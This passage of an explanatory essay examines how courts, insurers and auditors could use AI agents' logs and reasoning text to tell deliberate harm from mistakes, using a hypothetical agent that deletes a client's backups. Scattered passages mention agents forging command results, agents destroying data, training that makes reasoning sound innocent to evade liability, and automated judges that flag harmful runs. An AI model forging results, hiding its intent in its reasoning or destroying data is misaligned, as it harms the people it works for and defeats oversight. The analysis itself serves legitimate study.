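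Storing encrypted reasoning, as OpenAI's customers already can, is a possible compromise. After an incident, a court could order the developer to give the key to an independent expert, who would decrypt the customer's copy and disclose only the relevant passages. This would work only if the customer had saved the encrypted text and the developer still had the key. If the developer is also a defendant, it at least cannot delete the customer's copy. Ezell and colleagues propose similar arrangements for the model itself, such as supervised access on the developer's premises.

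### How liability affects what companies keep

A detailed log can harm the company that keeps it. In case B, it would show that the agent had read about the index, while a sparse log would let the company argue for case C. A company that expects lawsuits might therefore record less, or preserve only the logs that help it.

Deployers also have a reason to record more. A complete record of the agent's input is the best way to prove that it made an honest mistake, and a deployer can't know in advance whether an incident will turn out to be one. Logging rules should therefore specify the fields before any incident and have the software record them automatically. Yao would give this duty to whichever developer or deployer controls the logging system, and courts may penalise a party that fails to preserve evidence.

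Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, which requires incident reports, doesn't punish those who report, and removes identifying details. They contrast it with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fears of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. The aviation model works well for learning from incidents but doesn't settle compensation. A client that has lost its backups still has to find out whose agent deleted them and what the agent had read.

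Liability could also lead developers to train models whose reasoning sounds innocent. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect. A hash chain does not protect against this, because the misleading text would be in the log from the start. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each model version, covering the data, feedback and learning methods behind it. An investigator could use it to check whether training had penalised the reasoning for what it revealed.

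Developers would gain less from such training if courts gave more weight to what the agent had read and done than to its reasoning. But that could encourage another kind of evasion, since an agent that never looks inside a folder before deleting it will always seem to be in case C. A negligence claim would remove most of that advantage, because the court could ask whether the company should have made the agent look.

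## Would a court admit an agent's log, and how much would it prove?

An American court would probably admit the log of the disk-space run, because the tests for admitting a record are fairly easy to meet. How much the log would prove is less certain. As of early December 2026, no published ruling appears to have used an agent's log or reasoning text to decide what the agent intended, so lawyers have to work from general rules of evidence.

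The closest ruling is *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a federal magistrate judge in Kansas decided on 2 December 2026. Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark claim without a lawyer, let OpenAI's Codex agent work in a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. A court order allowed him to submit such files to an AI tool only after he certified certain safeguards in writing. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files never left his drive, but the judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) attributes its facts about the agent's actions to Tillman's deposition and emails, not to a log.

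Tillman had asked the judge to define submission as an AI program's "intentional" selection or review of files. According to Robinson, the judge answered that his program had intentionally reviewed Airbnb's documents, so the new wording would not help him. That loose use of "intentionally" was harmless in a dispute about confidentiality, but a claim that depends on the agent's aims would need evidence of those aims.

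### Proving that the log is genuine

Anyone who offers a log in court has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the log genuine. An engineer could explain how the harness records each step. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing, and Rule 902(14) does the same for copies that someone has verified, for example by comparing hashes. A company that kept a hash chain should have little trouble authenticating its log.

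A party can also authenticate a record under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules does not want courts to judge AI-generated evidence by this rule, though the rule may still suit simple machines such as electric scales. In an agent's log, the harness's timestamps are much like a scale's readings, while the reasoning text is AI output.

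A genuine log can still contain false entries, such as the command results that some agents forged during the Hugging Face incident. A draft Rule 901(c), aimed at deepfakes, might cover these entries, since its definition includes text. If one party produced evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item, the other party would have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges had dealt with deepfake issues.

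### Hearsay without a speaker

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so a model's reasoning text falls outside the definition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also considers the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output because an AI process can't be cross-examined, which also makes the text hard to test.

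Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that the hearsay rule and its exceptions would both apply to them. He points out that no rule now squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. His article is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

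One of those exceptions admits a person's statement of a present plan or state of mind, but generally not a statement of what the person remembers, offered to prove that it happened. If courts applied it to agents, they would probably admit "removing nightly-backups will free enough space", written just before the deletion, but not "I deleted the backups because I panicked", written the next morning. That distinction would suit agents well, because their explanations after the event are weaker evidence anyway.

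The engineer's instruction came from a person, but a request to free up space isn't an assertion, so it isn't hearsay either. If the engineer had written something more revealing, the client could usually use it against him as a party's own statement.

### Experts who interpret or rerun the agent

Jurors will need experts to help them understand the log, and Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The side calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

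The third and fourth requirements will be the hardest to meet for an expert who reruns the agent. The other side can ask whether the expert used the same model version, restored the agent's full input and ran enough repeats. Requiring a rerun to match the original run exactly would be too strict, because models often respond differently to the same input, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* notes. A fairer test is how often the agent deletes the folder when the expert changes nothing.

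The other side may also be entitled to see the expert's failed attempts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an environmental group's expert used GPT-4o to filter Shell's documents for relevance. On 18 May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to hand over the expert's prompts. The law firm Dechert believes this is the first federal decision of its kind. According to another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), the judge treated the filtering as part of the expert's methodology, which he called "fair ground for discovery". The group had relied on an agreement protecting experts' notes and drafts, but he did not think it clearly covered prompts.

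An expert in the disk-space case would write prompts and warning notes and change what was on the disk. By the same reasoning, the other side could ask for every version of the scenario, including those in which the agent left the folder alone. That would help expose an expert who had kept editing the scenario until the agent misbehaved.

### The stalled Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, but a party might offer an AI system's conclusions without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such conclusions to the same standard. The Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The law firm Baker Botts counts more than 70 written comments.

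Commenters disagreed about whether parties were offering AI evidence in court without an expert. One witness had searched for cases in which someone offered generative AI conclusions this way and found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both sides could be right, because evidence that nobody challenges may never appear in a written opinion.

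On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the proposed rule but did not advance it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output, and would allow other proof, such as validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed the rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

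Even if the rule is adopted, it may not apply to most of an agent's log, because it covers only AI output that would count as expert opinion if a witness gave it. When the disk-space agent writes that a folder is 212 GB and then deletes the folder, the sentence is part of the event in dispute, not an expert's opinion about it. The rule would matter more for an AI system's analysis of the log, such as the labels AI agents gave the attackers' motives in the Hugging Face investigation. If a party offered such labels without an expert, the judge would have to ask whether anyone had validated the labelling on similar transcripts and whether others could reproduce it.

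### When the log is missing or selective

A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. In the disk-space case, that duty would probably begin the morning the company discovered it had lost a client's backups. It should then stop routine deletion of session logs and ask the model's developer to keep any relevant records it has.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the parties present evidence about the missing log. A harsher remedy is an adverse inference, in which jurors may or must presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. The judge can order this only after finding that the party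 meant to deprive the other side of the records, so a client who can't prove what the agent intended without the log may have to prove that the company let it disappear for that purpose.

Rule 37(e) also doesn't help if the company never recorded the agent's input. Yao would go further than the rule and let courts treat missing, selectively designed or self-serving logs as evidence of a defective design, and draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. If the burden shifted, the deployer in the disk-space run would have to prove that the agent made an honest mistake.

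This would remove much of the advantage of keeping poor records, but a court should infer only what the missing records could have shown. If the agent's input is missing, a court could fairly presume that the agent had received the note about the index, which supports case B. It would not have the same reason to presume that destroying the backups was the agent's goal. Courts should also ask who chose the logging settings. Many logging tools leave out prompts and inputs by default, so a small company may not know that it can record them, and the vendor that set the default may be more to blame.

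Courts can order AI companies to keep and produce logs on a large scale. In copyright litigation brought by the *New York Times* and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all its output logs (Arnold & Porter, *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means*, 2025). In January 2026, the court upheld orders to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Those logs record conversations with users rather than agents' actions.

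The same court refused to make the *New York Times* produce records from the newspaper's own AI tool. It found them irrelevant to the main copyright issues, and lawyers would have had to check tens of thousands of entries for privileged material. A client who demands every log a deployer holds could meet the same objection. A narrower request, for earlier runs in which an agent deleted a folder and someone complained, would be easier to justify.

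Regulators can have trouble getting records too. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has ruled on that allegation.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to win some claims without a full log. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, without proof of carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules it replaces still cover earlier ones.

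The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, even if the defendant didn't mean to hide anything. If the defect, the causal link or both would be excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is so complex, the court must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

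A court would ask whether the agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect, which doesn't require a finding about intent. An agent that deletes valuable data could fail that test in case A, B or C.

However, the company and its client in the disk-space run could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers lost data only if they don't use the data for professional purposes, so someone whose agent deleted the family photographs would have a better case. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money, so the directive would not have covered Heyneman's unwanted sponsorship in Davos.

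EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and not all of them are ready. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new rules take effect that day, cover apps, software and AI, and let consumers claim for lost data. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. An EU directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so Austrian courts will have to apply existing law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

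A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants who have to prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What a stated plan proves

Once a court admits the log, it has to decide how much the reasoning text changes the odds that the agent intended the action. An example with invented numbers shows why a stated plan and the absence of one carry such different weight as evidence.

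Imagine 1,000 incidents like the disk-space run. The agent intended the loss in 100 of them, and the other 900 were accidents, so the probability of intent is 10% before anyone reads the text. (The example leaves out foreseen side effects.) Suppose a plan to remove the backups appears in the text in 60% of the intended cases and in 2% of the accidents, where the agent may have believed the backups were part of a test.

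A plan then appears in 60 intended cases and 18 accidents, and is missing from 40 intended cases and 882 accidents:

- probability of intent if the text states a plan = 60 / (60 + 18) ≈ 77%
- probability of intent if it doesn't = 40 / (40 + 882) ≈ 4%

The plan raises the probability of intent from 10% to 77%, while its absence lowers it only to 4%. Silence proves even less if the agent's text is less faithful:

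| Share of intended cases in which the text states the plan | Probability of intent if a plan appears | Probability of intent if no plan appears |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 77% | 4% |
| 20% | 53% | 8% |

With the least faithful agent, the absence of a plan in the log lowers the probability only from 10% to 8%. A deployer who relies on that absence should therefore have to show how often the model's plans appear in its logs in similar situations.

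The rate of false plans matters just as much. If a plan appeared in 10% of accidents instead of 2%, finding one would raise the probability of intent to only 40%. If the original rates held but only 1% of such losses were intended, finding a plan would raise the probability to about 23%. Nobody seems to have published any of these figures for real incidents.

Judges may not want jurors to do this arithmetic. In a 1996 rape appeal, England's Court of Appeal strongly discouraged lawyers from asking jurors to apply this kind of formula to the evidence. The formula is still useful to experts and to parties deciding whether to settle, because using it requires them to estimate how often an innocent agent would have written the same thing.

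### Civil and criminal standards of proof

In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. A stated plan would meet that standard at 77%, and only just at 53%. Many states require "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, and 77% might not be enough.

Criminal guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on that standard, but jurors who found intent whenever its probability was 77% would be wrong in nearly one case in four, so a prosecutor would need other evidence. Suppose the agent had listed the folder's contents and the list included backup files, and that this happens in 90% of intended cases and 15% of accidents. Among the cases with a stated plan, 54 intended cases and about 3 accidents would also include such a listing, and the probability of intent would rise to 95%.

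That calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which they probably aren't. An agent that names the backups in its plan has usually seen such a list, even if it wrongly believes the backups aren't real. Most of the 18 accidents with a stated plan would then include the list as well, and the probability would stay close to 77%. Investigators should therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on the plan or on whatever led the agent to write it.

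Even 95% would concern only the agent's intent, and the defendant in a criminal trial would be a person or a company. Just Security describes two cases that show how earlier warnings can matter when prosecutors try to prove a defendant's state of mind. In *People v. Knoller*, a California woman faced a murder charge after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and people had repeatedly warned her. The jury convicted her. Another jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that its executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous. A deployer's earlier logs could provide similar evidence of warnings, if prosecutors could show that someone had read them.

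### Text that sounds like a confession

These probabilities also depend on readers being able to tell a plan from a vague remark. Suppose they count remarks such as "cleaning up old data" as plans, and that these might appear in 80% of intended cases and 30% of accidents. Such a remark would raise the probability of intent from 10% to only 23%, but a juror who reads it as a confession may feel almost certain of intent.

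Confessions are persuasive largely because people usually have something to lose by confessing, though some confess to things they haven't done. An agent risks nothing by apologising, so an admission like the PocketOS agent's deserves much less weight. Knobe's experiments suggest that jurors who disapprove of the outcome may also be quicker to call it intentional.

Judges can limit this risk by excluding evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. That would be a good reason to exclude an apology written after the event, but not a specific plan written before the command. Under Rule 106, if one side quotes part of a record, the other can insist that jurors also see any other part that fairness requires. A lawyer who quoted an agent's mention of the index, for example, might also have to show jurors its prediction that the backup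 tool would rebuild the index.

Judges can also warn jurors about machine-generated evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests telling them that such evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. That wording suits a laboratory instrument better than an agent's reasoning, which may persuade jurors because it sounds like a person. A better instruction would explain that a model generated the text, that "I knew" in a log is not testimony, and that the text may leave out what influenced the agent. The same caution should apply when a deployer quotes "this folder contains only temporary files" from the log in its own defence.

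## How can insurers and auditors use the distinction?

The company's insurer will probably read the log of the disk-space run before any juror does, to learn what the company expected and decide whether to pay. An auditor may already have read earlier logs from the same agent to report on how well the company controls it. Because the auditor wants to know how often agents do harm on purpose, it has to classify thousands of runs instead of one.

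### Whose expectations count

Liability insurance covers harm that might happen, not harm the policyholder planned or knew was coming. *Strategies to Defeat an Insurer's Expected or Intended Defense*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, quotes the California Supreme Court's statement that the "concept of fortuity is basic to insurance law". America's first standard liability policy, drafted in 1940, covered damage "caused by accident" and excluded damage the insured caused intentionally, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Intent of an Action Determines Insurance Coverage* (2018). The 1966 version also excluded damage the insured expected. The standard form in the 2024–25 policy of the City of Kirkland, Washington, still excludes harm "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured".

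An AI agent isn't an insured, so its plan to destroy the backups doesn't by itself make the loss intended. Courts have reasoned similarly about employees. In *Liberty Surplus Ins. Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Constr. Co.* (2018), a 13-year-old girl had sued a construction company for carelessly hiring and supervising an employee who she alleged had sexually abused her. The Supreme Court of California judged the abuse from the company's viewpoint and held that even deliberate abuse could be an accident, because it could be a further event that the company didn't foresee when it deliberately hired the man.

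By that reasoning, the deployer's position is the same in cases A, B and C, because it asked only for a working build. The argument is strongest if the client sues over the deployer's own carelessness, as the girl did. If a court instead attributed the agent's knowledge to the deployer, the insurer could argue that the deployer "expected" the loss in cases A and B.

Kirkland's form also excludes claims for lost or corrupted electronic data, except claims for bodily injury, so the deployer would need a different policy to cover the lost backups. This would probably be technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which the law firm Fenwick says could cover liability for software failures. The expected-or-intended exclusion matters more for agents that damage physical things, such as one that manages a client's building and switches off the freezers to save electricity.

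### When the same harm happens again

The log of a first loss can help a policyholder get paid for that loss but hurt its claim for a second. The Eighth Circuit's decision in *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna Cas. & Sur. Co.* (1979) is an example. In February 1975, a sewage pump in Carter Lake, Iowa, overloaded and shut off, flooding a family's basement. City workers reset the pump, but the same failure flooded the basement five more times that year.

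The insurer argued that the later floods were "expected" because the city could reasonably have foreseen them. The court rejected that test because it would have made the policy almost useless. The city would be liable only for foreseeable floods, and the policy would cover none of them. The court held instead that harm is expected if the insured knew or should have known of a "substantial probability" of it, meaning that it was highly likely. The first flood was an accident, but the later ones were not, because by then the city knew the cause and had chosen to take the risk.

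With hindsight, the court put the chance of a repeat on any given day at about 2%. Over 90 days, the chance of at least one repeat is therefore 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or about 84%. A busy agent can reach a similar cumulative chance in an afternoon. Taken literally, this reasoning would leave a developer with a million customers without cover for almost any recurring fault. But the court was dealing with one pump and one basement, and a judge might hesitate to treat a statistical forecast about unknown customers in the same way.

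New York law is more favorable to policyholders. In the Second Circuit case *City of Johnstown New York v. Bankers Standard Insurance Company* (1989), a city had kept a landfill open after federal and state agencies reported contaminated groundwater nearby. The court held that neither a warning nor a calculated risk is enough to make damage expected. The insured must have intended the damage, or known that it would flow "directly and immediately" from a deliberate act. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, courts in other states, including New Jersey and Arizona, also look at what the insured actually knew.

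Suppose the building agent switches off the freezers and ruins a client's food, the company changes nothing, and three months later the agent does it again. The company's cover for the second loss might depend on the test like this:

| Test for "expected" | Someone had read the first log | Nobody had read it |
|---|---|---|
| Knew or should have known of a substantial probability (*Carter Lake*) | Probably expected | Expected if a careful company would have read it |
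| Actual knowledge | Depends on what the reader understood | Probably not expected |
| Intended, or known to follow directly and immediately (New York) | Probably not expected | Not expected |

*Carter Lake* may no longer describe even Iowa's law. The federal judges had to guess how Iowa's courts would rule. The state's Supreme Court has since treated an injury as expected if it was "practically certain", according to Carlton Fields' *Iowa Supreme Court Finds Fatality Allegedly Caused by Gross Negligence*. In another case, though, the Iowa Supreme Court approved an instruction that asked jurors what the insureds "should reasonably have expected", so a log the insured never read could still affect coverage there.

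The distinction between a mistake and a knowing act affects whether a second loss counts as a repeat. Carter Lake's floods all had the same cause, but two losses caused by an agent may not. Suppose the first freezer log shows that the agent misread a temperature sensor, and the company replaces the sensor. If the agent later reads the temperature correctly and switches off the freezers anyway, the company can argue that it had no reason to expect this second kind of failure. That argument would be much weaker if the first log had already shown the agent accepting the loss of the food.

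A cheap fix can also prevent more losses after the first. In January 1976, Carter Lake installed an alarm that rang at the police station whenever the pumps stopped. The pumps stopped several more times, but workers restarted them before anything flooded.

An insurer can also lose the right to rely on a log if it waits too long to question coverage. Carter Lake's insurer ran the city's defence for months before warning that it might not pay for the later floods, so the court made it pay for three of them. An insurer that receives the agent's logs with the first claim will find it hard to argue later that it didn't know the facts.

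Kirkland's form also doesn't cover damage that a main insured, or any employee with authority to report claims, knew about before the policy began. An agent is neither, so damage recorded only in an unread log probably wouldn't count as known under this clause.

### Exclusions that make intent irrelevant

Since January 2026, American insurers have had an easier way to avoid these disputes. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms, has published three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

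- **CG 40 47** removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and completed work.

CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text or code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. If the exclusion applies, the company has no cover, regardless of whether the agent acted on purpose, knowingly or by mistake.

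*Arising Out of AI* (Lyons, 2026) explains that older policies covered many AI losses because they didn't exclude AI. Insurers worry that one fault can now produce thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly calibrated vision system could pass an entire production run of defective goods before anyone noticed.

Policyholders will probably dispute how far "arising out of" extends. Kirkland's form excludes harm arising out of cars and aircraft, and adds that this applies even to claims of careless supervision. CG 35 08 has no such sentence, so a company could argue that the claim arises from its own poor supervision and not from the AI. Courts often interpret ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour. The insurer would reply that without the AI there would have been no claim. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret such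 exclusions.

It was also too early in July to know how many insurers would use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who follows these filings, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were seeking regulators' permission, but that it might be unclear how many had adopted them until policies came up for renewal. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Others have gone further than ISO. Berkley, for example, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance, which might otherwise pay for the lost backups.

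### Cyber insurance and policies for AI

Deployers usually want to show that harm was unintended, but cyber insurance can reverse this. Coverage often depends on terms such as "unauthorized access" or "malicious activity", and an agent may have had valid credentials from the start, as Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) points out. A deployer making a claim may therefore try to show that the agent broke into a system or did damage on purpose. The same deployer might tell the client's lawyers that the agent made an honest mistake. The insurer and the lawyers could check both accounts against the same log.

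Carrier Management (2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies after AI developers disclosed attacks by their agents. According to Life Insurance International, the *Financial Times* saw documents in which Beazley and QBE would limit payouts for specified AI losses to roughly 10% of a policy's value. Beazley said its changes were still in development and weren't in any active policy. QBE said its core cyber policy would still fully cover a conventional cyber incident that began with AI.

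Other insurers sell separate AI liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and several startups, whose policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

These insurers differ in how closely they want to monitor their clients' AI use. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes a policy from the startup Testudo for companies that use other firms' generative AI. The policy covers negligent errors, property damage and bodily injury, among other things, and comes with a promise of no "invasive, time-consuming audits". The description doesn't mention any duty to keep logs. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block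 bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

Testudo's approach is easier to sell, but after a loss the insurer may have only the records the client kept. Harbor's would give the insurer its own copy of the evidence. It could also make it harder for the insurer to refuse a later claim, because an insurer that had watched an agent make the same mistake twice would struggle to argue that it hadn't been told about the problem.

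### What an auditor can check

An auditor can test a company's controls without deciding what any agent intended. For a random sample of runs, the auditor can check whether the log includes what the agent read, whether the approval settings matched the company's policy, and whether anyone has altered the entries. Two competent auditors should get the same results from these checks.

Independent auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under the standard, a company should decide when its AI systems record event logs, and should have logging on at least while a system is in use. A company can meet that requirement without classifying an agent's actions as deliberate or accidental.

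That second task needs an automated judge if there are thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues built one for their study of agents that cause harm during ordinary computer tasks. One AI model summarises each run step by step, using screenshots as evidence. Another lists the safe and harmful behaviour in the summary, then gives a score, an explanation and a severity grade from "none" to "critical". The judge flags any run that scores above a set threshold.

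The judge uses the agent's reasoning text to distinguish deliberate harm from slips, so it can make the same mistakes as a human reading it. OpenAI's Operator doesn't show its reasoning, so Jones and colleagues needed a more capable model to summarise its runs from actions and screenshots alone.

Three researchers reviewed samples of the judge's verdicts and, by majority vote, confirmed 79.5% of the flagged runs they checked. A flag counted as correct only if the judge was right about what happened, whether it was harmful in context, what the user wanted and what the agent's reasoning showed. In four sets of especially severe tests on Claude Opus 4.5, the share of flags they confirmed ranged from about 61% to 89%. They also agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 runs it had rated harmless, but the sample was so small that the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

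An auditor can't simply apply these figures to a company's logs, because they measure how often a judge's verdict was correct, which depends on how common harm is. Harm was common in the tests by Jones and colleagues because they had reworded the tasks until agents misbehaved. They call the figures true positive and true negative rates, but those terms usually mean the share of all harmful runs that a judge catches and the share of all harmless runs that it passes.

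### Why rare cases produce false alarms

Suppose a company has 100,000 runs and agents deliberately caused harm in 100 of them. A judge catches 80 of the 100 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 runs. That makes 1,998 false alarms, so only 80 of the 2,078 flags are correct, or about 4%. The false-alarm rate has to be very low before most flags are right:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
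|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

An insurer that set premiums from the raw flags would put the rate of deliberate harm at about 2.1%, some 20 times the true figure of 0.1%. There is a standard correction:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of harmful runs caught − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.02078 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02), which is the correct 0.1%. But if the judge's real false-alarm rate is 1.9% and the insurer assumes 2%, the share of runs flagged falls to 1.98% and the formula gives a negative rate. An insurer would have to measure the judge's errors far more precisely than a sample of 50 runs allows.

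A second judge with the same error rates could recheck the flagged runs. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would keep 64 of the 80 correct flags and only about 40 of the false ones, so about 62% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two judges would probably share many mistakes, because a misleading sentence in the reasoning text could fool both.

It would usually be better to start with the damage. An auditor can use file records, refunds and complaints to find the runs in which something was lost, without judging what any agent intended. Suppose there are 500 such runs, including all 100 deliberate ones. The judge would still catch 80 of those and would wrongly flag only 8 (2%) of the other 400, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. This method would miss deliberate attempts that failed and losses that nobody had noticed yet. But 500 runs are few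 enough for people to read the important parts of each, and they could then use the judge as a second opinion.
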